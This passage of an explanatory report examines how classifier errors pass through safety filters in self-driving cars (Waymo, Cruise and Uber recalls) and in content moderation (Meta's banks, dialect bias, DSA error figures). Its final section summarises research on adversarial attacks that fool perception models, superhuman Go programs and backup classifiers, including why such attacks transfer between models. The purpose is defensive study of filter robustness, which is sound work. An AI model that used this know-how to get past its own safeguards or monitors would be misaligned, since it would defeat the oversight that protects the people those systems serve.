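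The repair may not have fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the repair. Investigators have not yet determined whether these later violations have the same cause as the earlier ones.

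Freeway construction zones have been at least as hard to handle. One Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes the problem to the cars putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

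Waymo's remedy addressed both possibilities by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight against other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one, so slowing down no longer depends on a confident label. Waymo took steps to identify planned construction zones in advance and to let remote staff help more when a car enters one. Its cars returned to the freeways on 25 June.

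Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars had eight more closed-lane incidents. Waymo updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often, but three days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). In mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*), and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. A new recall covered 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a lasting fix (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

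These failures were also clustered. Five of the six Phoenix cases happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. The filing doesn't specify whether the seven cars met the same set of cones, but the pattern resembles the case in which two cars hit the same towed pickup.

Waymo filed its second November recall after a car was following a traffic officer's directions, had its view of the officer briefly blocked, and was then in a collision. The update, which Waymo completed on 6 November, is meant to improve how its cars respond to manual commands at intersections, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the two accounts suggest that the car did not retain the officer's instruction once it could no longer see the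 officer.

### A hazard the car did detect

In another case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but drove in anyway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes the defect as slowing without stopping after detecting such a hazard.

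Here the description gave the car the information it needed to stop, but the car responded wrongly, so more accurate perception would not have helped much. A test with a made-up report of deep water could also have exposed this fault, whereas a made-up crash report would not have revealed the error in San Francisco.

As an interim measure, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. A restriction like this works whether the fault lies in the car's perception or its response, which is also why Waymo could stop the freeway incidents before it had a final fix.

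### Sorting the cases

The table below sorts the cases by the kinds of misdescription introduced earlier. The cause of one case, a recall over chains and gates, is unclear.

| Case | Kind of misdescription | What the car got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Wrong class, lost history, wrong intent | A woman crossing the road became a series of objects standing still or following a lane |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Wrong event type, after patchy tracking | A frontal impact became a side impact |
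| Towed pickup, 2023 | Wrong intent (predicted path) | The software mispredicted the pickup's movement |
| Utility pole, 2024 | Wrong severity score | The pole had a low damage score, and the map lacked a road edge |
| Chains and gates, 2025 | Unclear | Either detection or response |
| School buses, 2025 | Wrong intent | The car judged that it was in the way |
| Construction zones, 2026 | Object missed, at least in some cases | The car drove past closure signs or between cones |
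| Traffic officer, 2026 | Lost history, apparently | The instruction lapsed when the view was blocked |
| Flooded road, 2026 | None | The car detected the water but did not stop |

In most of these cases, the car had detected something where the danger was. The software's description of the scene included the woman in Tempe, the pole and the school buses, but with the wrong label, path or score. Better sensors help when an object is missing from the description, but they do much less when the software detects the object and then misjudges what it will do.

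Ignoring labels and avoiding any occupied space would not always help either. That rule works for a pole or a pickup in the car's lane. In Tempe, it would have reacted about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the woman was already partly in the lane, so it could have reduced the car's speed but probably not prevented the collision. It would not help with the school buses, because the car must wait for a stopped bus even when the space beside it is empty. The filter needs information about what the flashing lights mean and whether they still apply.

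No case in the table involves positions that were simply out of date. Such errors may be rare, or they may seldom appear in filings. The table omits Tesla's warning system for poor visibility, which is discussed in the section on whether a system can notice that its own perception has failed. It also omits a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury, and the NTSB has opened its own investigation.

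### What the reports can't show

These cases show that inherited failures happen in real traffic, and Tempe shows one in detail, but they don't establish how common such failures are. Waymo counted twelve citations for passing school buses, but its filing doesn't give the number of encounters with stopped buses, which could be a thousand or a million. In an email to Waymo, NHTSA official Topka (2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) referred to 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district alone. The two figures measure different things, since Waymo counted only citations it had linked to the defect.

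Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that its subsystem could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. NHTSA later analysed 2,759 reports from Cruise, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) lists five collisions with pedestrians among those 1,113, three of them with injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the collision. Cruise had selected the reports as relevant, so five out of 1,113 is not the chance of a collision whenever a Cruise car met a pedestrian.

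A good overall record can also hide a blind spot. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could be true even if the cars repeatedly drive into closed lanes, since none of the 11 incidents in autumn 2026 led to a crash. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode. In 33, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car struck something in only two, and neither involved a pedestrian. Nobody could have learned from those totals that the system made no allowance for jaywalking.

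The reports also leave out the times when a filter prevented an accident. In the invented risk calculation above, the filter stopped nearly 99,000 unsafe actions and let 6,000 through. A regulator's files would include some of the 6,000 and hardly any of the 99,000, which makes filters look worse than they are. This also makes inherited failures stand out, because a filter that caught every planning mistake would leave only inherited failures to investigate. A filter can therefore be very useful even if many of the recorded crashes come from inherited failures.

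It is often unclear whether a separate filter was involved. Waymo says a validation layer checks every path its cars propose, but none of its recall filings discussed here mentions that layer. If the layer works as described, it must have allowed the cars to drive towards the pole and past the buses. The filings don't show whether it received the same wrong information as the planner, or had accurate information and a rule that permitted the action. These recalls show cars acting on bad descriptions. In some of them, it is reasonable to infer that a filter inherited the error, but Waymo has not published the records that would confirm it.

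Some of the filings are vague about the cause. The "and/or" in the construction-zone recall allows for a perception failure, a bad decision, or both. Waymo kept that wording when it amended the 17 June filing on 2 July. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes collisions with chains and gates to how the company's cars detected the barriers "or" how they responded. That recall covered 1,212 vehicles, and the filing mentions 16 collisions without specifying how many involved perception failures. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in the form's separate field for the cause.

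Company accounts can differ from other evidence too. Cruise's filing describes the pedestrian as thrown onto the ground in front of the car. Koopman, working from the commissioned reports, found that she was at least partly on the car's bonnet before it ran her over. Parts of those reports are blacked out, and he advises readers to assume that both present Cruise in the most favourable light. The reports also don't cover safety engineering practices. The NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash is stronger evidence because independent investigators examined the sensor playback, although they too relied on data the company provided.

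Claims that a repair would have prevented a crash need similar caution. Uber and Cruise both reported that their updated software would have handled the original event correctly. This is weak evidence, because engineers knew every detail of the event when they wrote the update. Handling new scenes of the same kind is harder. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again little more than three months after the whole fleet had received the June remedy.

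## How do classifier errors travel through content moderation?

Social media platforms check posts in stages, and an error at one stage can carry over to the next. If the first check passes a harmful post, later checks may never receive it. If a platform wrongly adds an image to a database of banned images, it can block that image every time someone posts it. Platforms can also train new classifiers on posts that people mislabeled.

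### From upload to appeal

The details vary by platform, but a post typically goes through these steps:

1. Matching software compares the post with a bank, a database of material that the platform has already judged.
2. A cheap classifier scores the post for different kinds of violation.
3. If the platform also has a costlier model, that model rechecks the posts that the cheap classifier flagged.
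4. Human reviewers judge some of the flagged posts, along with posts that users have reported.
5. The platform leaves the post up, shows it to fewer people, puts a warning screen over it or removes it.
6. The person who posted it can appeal.

The matching software and the models are upstream classifiers, and the enforcement step is the safety filter, which is often a hard gate like those used with chatbots.

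According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts, comments and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. Automation handled over 99% of spam removals but only 11% of removals for violence and incitement, presumably because threats depend more on context.

Facebook's software estimates how likely a post is to break the rules, and it can remove the post at once if the estimate is high. The estimate, the severity of the possible violation and how fast the post is spreading also help determine which posts go to human reviewers. A harmful post with a low estimate is therefore likely to stay up and unlikely to reach a person who would recognise the problem.

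Sometimes appeals also depend on classifiers. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes an example in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). Early in the Israel-Gaza war in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove posts from the region. It removed a video about a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital and then rejected the user's appeal. Both decisions were automatic and relied on a classifier score, so the appeal did not independently check the removal.

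### The limit set by the first check

Suppose a first check flags 80% of violating posts, and a second check confirms 95% of the violations it receives. Together they catch 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of violations. A perfect second check would raise this only to 80%, because it would never receive the other 20%.

The same limit applies to any cascade, a pipeline in which only the cases flagged by the first check reach later ones. If the first check flags a share r₁ of violations and the second confirms a share r₂ of those, the cascade catches r₁ × r₂ of all violations. That can't exceed r₁, and adding more checks can't raise it. In this example, where the second check confirms 95% of the violations it receives, improving the first check from 80% to 90% would raise the total from 76% to 85.5%, while a perfect second check would raise it only to 80%.

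The second check is still useful because it removes false alarms. The table uses invented numbers to show how a million posts move through the cascade. The first check wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts, and the second clears 90% of those.

| Stage | Violating posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posted | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged by the first check | 8,000 | 19,800 |
| Confirmed by the second check | 7,600 | 1,980 |

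The second check reduces the number of harmless posts the platform removes from nearly 20,000 to about 2,000, but makes it miss another 400 violations.

One of the Oversight Board's cases involved a Facebook post in Polish with a picture of a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. The text referred to curtains that hang themselves and to "spring cleaning", and the Board read it as encouraging transgender people to kill themselves. Meta's automated systems missed these references, and Meta initially left the post up. The Oversight Board concluded that the systems that choose posts for human review need training in coded language, as do the systems that enforce the rules. If both miss the same code, human reviewers who would understand it may never receive the post. (Deliberate evasion is the subject of the next section.)

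User reports can catch posts that the first check misses. When Facebook decides to leave a reported post up, the person who reported it can ask for another review. In the first half of 2025, users in the EU made 1.94 million such requests about ordinary content, and Facebook removed 190,252 items as a result. But this works only if someone sees the post, recognises the problem and reports it. Some anti-vaccine groups on Facebook have called themselves "dinner parties", and their members are unlikely to report one another's posts.

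### How to count the misses

A platform that reviews only flagged posts will greatly underestimate its misses. In the example above, reviewers would find that the second check wrongly cleared 400 of the 8,000 violations it received, a miss rate of 5%. The full cascade missed 2,400 of the 10,000 violations, or 24%. The other 2,000 are among the 972,200 posts that the first check passed, which the platform doesn't review.

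To find the violations its first check missed, the platform has to have people review a random sample of the posts that passed. They would have to review many posts because only about 1 in 490 is a violation. A sample of 1,000 posts would contain about two. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 21, but chance could easily make that 12 or 30. If reviewers found 21, the platform could conclude only that its first check catches between 74% and 88% of violations. It would need a sample of similar size for each language or type of harm it measured separately. The platform could review fewer posts by sampling more heavily from those that scored just below the threshold, but it would still need to include some with very low scores, because violations in a blind spot would score that low.

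Meta describes two practices that can help. Before fully launching a new automated tool, it runs the tool on current content without letting it act, and human reviewers assess what the tool would have done. After launch, Meta audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and its reviewers. These audits can reveal misses only if they include posts the algorithms took no action on.

Misses also affect training. Meta uses its reviewers' decisions to retrain its classifiers and update its lists of known violations. If a classifier never flags a certain kind of post, reviewers will label few examples of it, and the next version will have little to learn from. Random samples can also supply some of the missing examples.

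### A cartoon in the wrong bank

Meta's banks contain hashes, strings of data computed from images or videos. Software compares new uploads, and sometimes existing posts, with these hashes. A match can lead to removal, a warning screen or no action, depending on the bank.

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that a reviewer mistakenly added the image to an image bank for criminal organisations. In January 2022, matching software found the post and Meta removed it. The post had three views, and nobody had reported it.

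Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree before an image went into this kind of bank, so presumably two people made the same mistake. The software then applied their decision to every copy of the cartoon it found. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals, or 98%. In the case that reached the Board, Meta upheld the removal but now cited its rule against violence and incitement.

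The successful appeals restored individual posts but left the image in the bank, where it could cause more removals. The number of appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but Meta had still not reviewed the entry a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then took the image out of the bank, restored the remaining posts and reversed the penalties on users' accounts. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals, so it is unclear how many people lost a post and never appealed.

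Meta agreed to some of the Board's recommendations. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes several measures:

- When an image draws an unusual number of appeals, alerts go to operations teams, who can take it out of the bank.
- They can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects it from future removal.
- More teams were expected to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if enough of the appeals succeed.
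- For some established banks, teams pick out items with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review.

A circuit breaker would probably have stopped the cartoon removals long before the 210th successful appeal. But it depends on appeals, and people appeal only when Meta removes something. If a reviewer put a harmful image into an ignore bank by mistake, the software would leave every copy up, and there would be no removals to appeal. Meta would have to rely on user reports or its own audits to find the error.

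Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that figures for one component would be misleading because a later step may correct the first step's errors. Later steps can correct wrongful removals, as the 210 successful appeals show, but they can't correct a violation that the first step misses and they never receive.

Banks can also lack entries they should have. In 2024 the Board examined two AI-made or AI-altered nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had added the American image to a bank because of media reports. The Indian image had no such coverage, and Meta added it only after the Board asked. The bank had inherited a blind spot from the news media, which is a bigger problem for private individuals, whose cases rarely make the news.

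One wrong entry may also affect several companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, pointed out in its comment on the cartoon case that Meta takes part in an industry database of shared hashes (CDT, 2022). It was unclear whether Meta's own banks included those hashes.

Appeals still reverse some kinds of removal very often. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU complained about 41,393 removals for cybersecurity violations, and Facebook restored 38,730 items after such complaints. That is a ratio of 94%, compared with 35% for all ordinary content, although some of the restored items may relate to complaints from earlier periods. The high ratio could come from one faulty rule or bank entry, or from many separate mistakes.

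### Labels that become training data

To train a classifier for offensive language, researchers usually pay people to label thousands of posts. If the labellers misunderstand a dialect, the classifier can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offence.

In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that the labels in widely used hate-speech datasets were correlated with features of African American English. Models they trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or came from someone who identified as African American. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which reviews this research, also covers an experiment in which labellers flagged fewer such tweets when they were told about the dialect. At least part of the problem was therefore that labellers lacked context.

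Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the problem in classifiers trained on five sets of labelled tweets. All five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English than for Standard American English. This difference alone doesn't prove bias, because the two groups of tweets may also differ in content, but finding it across five datasets makes chance an unlikely explanation.

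An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss errors that a classifier learned from its training labels. Developers often test a classifier on posts set aside from the same labelled collection they used to train it. If the labellers consistently marked harmless dialect as offensive, a classifier that does the same is scored as correct on those posts. A better test uses new labels from people who speak the dialect.

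The error can then pass from the classifier to a language model when the classifier is used to make the model less toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu and colleagues tested several detoxification methods, including one that uses a classifier to steer the model away from toxic words as it writes. The methods reduced toxic output, but the models also became worse at understanding and continuing text in African American English and tended to avoid mentioning minority identities. The researchers traced this to the same false correlations in the labelled data.

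In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl and colleagues studied methods that include filtering a model's training text by toxicity score. They tested the resulting models on Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders and ethnic backgrounds, and on tweets in African American English. The automatic toxicity scores improved, but the models handled text about marginalised groups or in their dialects less well. After strong filtering, human raters also often disagreed with the classifier about which of the remaining outputs were toxic. A labeller's misunderstanding could therefore affect a model that was never trained on the original label, because a classifier that learned from the label was used to filter the model's training text.

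Developers can reduce the bias without relabelling everything. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to recognise toxic sentences while discouraging it from using features of African American English. This substantially reduced false alarms on that dialect, with little effect on how well the classifier detected hate speech. But developers can use this method only for a dialect they already know the classifier treats unfairly.

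### Dialect tests of current tools

These biases persist. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Perspective, the open-source Detoxify models and three sentiment-scoring tools on text from YouTube and Twitter and transcripts of spoken interviews. It found bias against African American English expressions in most of the tools. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model. On average, the model scored African American English 1.8 times as high as Standard American English for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate".

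You can't tell from an average score how many harmless posts a platform would remove, because that depends on the threshold. If nearly all the scores are far below the threshold, even a large ratio changes few decisions. Ghimire built an interactive tool that lets users move the threshold and see how a seemingly neutral setting affects the two dialects differently.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that check a user's written request before an image generator draws anything. The researchers started with 4,616 requests in Standard American English and produced a version of each in five other dialects, including African American, Chicano and Singaporean English, for a total of 27,696 requests. Because all six versions of a request ask for the same picture, any difference in a filter's verdicts on them should come from the wording.

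The same dialect can cause false alarms in one filter and misses in another. The NSFW-T filter flagged too many harmless requests in dialect, and Latent Guard over-flagged toxic ones. OpenAI's Moderation API, which developers use to screen text and images, detected too few of the toxic requests. A developer who has read only the older research might expect a dialect to make filters too strict, and fail to look for misses.

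The dialect versions were translated from the original requests by a method that starts from a few examples, so they may differ from what speakers of these dialects would write. The test is better evidence that wording affects the verdict than of how often real users encounter the problem.

The Oversight Board warns companies against judging their models only on English, or on combined tests that give English too much weight. A classifier could do very well on such a test while missing most violations in Amharic, which tens of millions of people speak.

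### Official error rates

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to report the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use a common template, which cover July to December 2025. The table shows eight platforms' self-reported figures. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct, precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of violations that the system flagged, so a recall of 52% means the system missed 48% of violations.

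| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

A moderation system can be highly accurate and still miss many violations. Facebook's system was right almost 100% of the time but flagged only about half of the violations. This is possible because violations are rare, so most of the system's correct decisions were to leave harmless posts alone.

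YouTube's figures for user content are more extreme. If all three describe the same set of items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules, and the system flagged roughly 1 in 670 of them. A system that never flagged anything would also have been 98.9% accurate. YouTube's moderation seems unlikely to work this badly, and the company may have counted something unusual. We can't tell from the published figures how much YouTube misses.

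A high recall can be misleading too. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review in the same period, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were correct. These figures match the recall and precision in the table, so TikTok's "recall" appears to be the share of the violations it found that its automated systems handled. If so, violations that nobody found don't count, and TikTok could miss half of all violations and still report 93.8%.

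TikTok (2025) claimed 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, but its next report, which uses the new template, gives 91.8% for the second half. The drop is more likely due to a change in definition than to a sudden decline in performance.

Before the new template, Meta used the automation overturn rate, the percentage of items it acted on automatically and later restored. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. It ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese for ordinary Facebook content, with English at 10.7%. The combined figure covers a different set of actions, so it is not an average of the language figures.

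Meta describes the overturn rate as only a rough indicator, since some posts are restored for reasons other than error and some errors are never reversed. A low rate in a language could mean that the classifier works well there, that few users appeal, or that whoever handles the appeals makes the same mistakes as the classifier. The rate also includes only posts that Meta acted on, so a classifier that flagged almost nothing could still have a low overturn rate.

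The reports also cover languages unevenly. Under the template, platforms should report figures for all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram did. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest provided no breakdown. None of these formats separates dialects within a language, so the bias against African American English would not show up even in a complete report.

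The public records don't make it easy to trace an error to a particular stage either. Platforms must submit a record of each moderation decision to an EU database. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as not automated, although it had supposedly dealt with almost all the posts on the day they appeared.

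### Why platforms use cascades anyway

A cascade greatly reduces the work of review. If the second check in the million-post example is a person who takes 30 seconds per post, reviewing everything would take about 8,300 hours, while reviewing only the 27,800 flagged posts would take 232 hours. The same reasoning applies if the second check is a large language model that costs many times as much per post as the first classifier. The Oversight Board, which has criticised many of Meta's automated decisions, accepts that automation is essential for finding violations at this scale.

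Automation is also faster than human review. Matching software can block a known image before anyone else sees it. When users in the EU report content to Facebook as illegal, a person handles the notice. The median time to act is 9.2 hours, during which a terrorist video could spread widely.

The third reason is to spare reviewers from disturbing material. Meta acknowledges that the work can be difficult, and it requires the companies that employ its reviewers to provide psychological support. But the order of the checks does little to reduce their exposure. In the example, reviewers still receive 8,000 of the 10,000 violations, and violations make up 29% of what they review instead of 1%. The protection comes from removing material without human review. Facebook removed about 378,000 items for child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity in the EU in the first half of 2025, 77% of them automatically.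 Banks are especially useful because reviewers don't have to look at another copy of an image they have already judged.

A platform can keep most of these benefits and miss fewer violations by making the first check more sensitive. Suppose that with a lower threshold, the first check flags 95% of violations but also 10% of harmless posts. With the same second check, the cascade would catch 90% of violations instead of 76%. Reviewers would need about 904 hours to check the 108,500 flagged posts, which is nearly four times the original workload but only about a ninth of the time needed to review everything.

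Random sampling takes less time than that. Reviewing 10,000 of the posts that the first check passed would take 83 hours, adding about a third to the original 232. But it requires human reviewers, and some platforms are cutting their numbers. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler (2026). Its moderation staff for the region had fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

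## What changes when someone sets out to fool the classifier?

Most of the errors described so far were accidental. But the anti-vaccine groups that called themselves "dinner parties" presumably chose the name to avoid attention. When people pick their inputs to fool a classifier, its error rate on ordinary data no longer limits how often it fails.

### The average case and the worst case

Suppose a classifier gets one input in a million wrong. A platform that checks 10 million posts a day would have about 10 misses a day from ordinary use. But if someone finds an input the classifier gets wrong and posts it 1,000 times, the classifier will miss it all 1,000 times, and will keep missing it until someone at the platform notices.

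The ordinary error rate is an average:

average error = the sum of p(x) × e(x) over all inputs x

Here p(x) is the share of ordinary inputs that are x, and e(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. An attacker can ignore p(x) and cares only about the largest e(x) among the inputs they can produce, which is 1 if the classifier gets any of those inputs wrong.

Testing on more ordinary data doesn't solve this. If engineers test 3 million random inputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate on such inputs is below one in a million. The classifier could still have many blind spots that ordinary inputs almost never hit. The risk from an attacker depends on how hard these blind spots are to find and how soon the defenders notice that someone has found one.

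In the board game Go, a program's worst-case performance can be far below its average. The best Go programs play far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that were trained specifically to beat them and succeeded without playing Go well. Human experts could copy the strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs. This is surprising because every opponent in Go is trying to win, so strong average play should be good evidence of strong worst-case play.

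According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an adversary can often reduce an image classifier from better-than-human accuracy to random guessing.

### One success against the classifier and the filter

If the filter relies on the classifier's output, an attacker who fools the classifier may not need to attack the filter separately. In the invented risk calculation above, the system carried out an unsafe action in 6 of every 100,000 decisions. An attacker who could cause the perception error at will would raise that to 1 in 2, the rate at which the planner proposed an unsafe action when perception was wrong.

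Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested this in simulation with openpilot, driver-assistance software that steers a car and keeps its distance from the car ahead. They altered the output of its perception model by amounts that earlier attacks had produced, making the car ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away or bending the intended path. Without safety interventions, the car collided or left its lane in every run. The table shows the share of these accidents that each intervention prevented on its own, with 120 runs for each type of error.

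| Perception error | Emergency braking, fooled data | Emergency braking, independent data | Simulated driver |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance to the car ahead | 19% | 100% | 40% |
| Path of the road | 40% | 41% | 48% |
| Both | 26% | 42% | 69% |

For distance errors, the braking rule prevented all the accidents when it used independent data, but fewer than a fifth when it used the data under attack. The first result is a best case, because the simulation assumed that the attack could not affect the independent source. A later section discusses whether using different sensors achieves this in practice. Independent data made almost no difference for errors about the road's path, because emergency braking isn't designed to correct steering.

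Adding more checks sometimes led to more accidents. With both errors present, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding independent emergency braking and a check that keeps commands within fixed limits lowered that to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking overriding the driver. But with only the command check added, the figure was 38%, so the command check may be the larger cause.

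An attacker may not need to fool perception for long. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated a car following another on a highway. No runs ended in a collision when perception worked normally, but 27.3% did when the car ahead vanished from the perception system's output for more than 0.4 seconds. The emergency braking followed its specification, but it treated the reappearing car as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Uber's software similarly lost an object's history in the Tempe crash.

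The researchers reduced the collision rate to 9.4% by making the car slow down whenever its perception became unstable, which added 6.8% to travel time. They also tested phantom obstacles, which triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the car braked cut false emergency braking by 64%, although such a rule also delays braking for real obstacles.

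Both studies inserted the errors directly into the perception output, so they show what happens after an attack succeeds but not how often attacks would succeed.

### Why an input that fools one model often fools others

A backup classifier helps only if it gets the right answer when the main one is fooled. Often it doesn't, because an input made to mislead one model also misleads others, an effect researchers call transfer.

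The influential *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that are highly predictive of the right label but brittle and incomprehensible to people. For example, photographs of stop signs might share a faint texture that people never notice. A model that uses the texture would be more accurate on ordinary photographs. A second model trained on the same photographs would also gain accuracy by using it, even if its design is different. If both models use the texture, a change that disrupts it can mislead both. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that such features can account for much, if not all, of neural networks' accuracy on some standard image collections.

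Transfer also depends on how models arrange features internally. A network often represents more features than it has separate directions for, so the features overlap, and a change aimed at one affects others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proves that if one model's arrangement is a rotation of another's, the same changes to the input are the most damaging for both. This is because the overlap between two features depends on the angle between them, which rotation doesn't change.

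The paper's next experiment used pairs of models trained from different random starting points. When all the features in the training data were correlated, the models arranged them similarly and 98% of attacks transferred. The rate fell to 33% when features were correlated only in pairs, and to 5% when they were uncorrelated. So the structure of the data can give two models the same weaknesses even if they otherwise share only their design.

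Whether a backup will resist an attack is hard to predict from a list of its differences from the main classifier. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that whether an attack on one detector also fooled another depended on how much network design, pretraining and training data they shared. One type of attack was more sensitive to the design, and another to the pretraining and data. Two detectors could therefore be fairly independent under one attack and fail together under another. Each detector was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

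Hardening both models in the same way can also make their weaknesses more similar. In adversarial training, a common method, developers add misleading inputs with the correct labels to the training data. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that models trained this way focus on the same meaningful parts of an image, such as the object itself, and that attacks on those parts transfer between them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found the same pattern across different network designs. A simple attack transferred between hardened models about as well as one designed to transfer. Each hardened model may still be harder to fool than an ordinary one, but a second hardened model adds less protection than its own test results suggest.

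Suppose an attacker fools the main classifier in half of all attempts. If 5% of those successes also fool the backup, both fail in 2.5% of attempts. If 98% do, both fail in 49%, and the backup is almost useless. Even the 2.5% is not a firm limit, because an attacker who knows about the backup can look for inputs that fool both. (How often real AI safeguards miss the same cases is covered in a later section.)

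Agreement between several readings doesn't prove that they are right. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents that help run electricity grids, notes that standard checks for bad data flag readings that don't fit together. Coordinated false readings pass those checks if they match a possible state of the grid.

### From a fooled classifier to a harmful act

Research on attacks often measures only how many video frames the classifier gets wrong. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether those errors would make a car run a stop sign. They filmed altered signs on a real road, measured how often four object detectors missed them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control.

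The attacks made the detectors miss the stop sign in 5% to 71% of cases, but the car did not run the sign in any trial at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

Tracking made the difference because a tracker starts following an object after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after a longer run of misses. The attacks worked best at a distance, and by the time the car had to brake, the detector had found the sign often enough for the tracker to keep following it. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one detector still found the altered sign 90% of the time at 15 to 20 metres.

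A rough calculation shows how much protection this gives. One tracker in the study drops an object after 40 misses in a row. If the detector misses the sign in 71% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of missing it throughout a given run of 40 frames is 0.71⁴⁰, or about one in a million. At a 98% miss rate, the chance is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the first figure is too low, but a moderately better attack can still have a much larger effect on the car.

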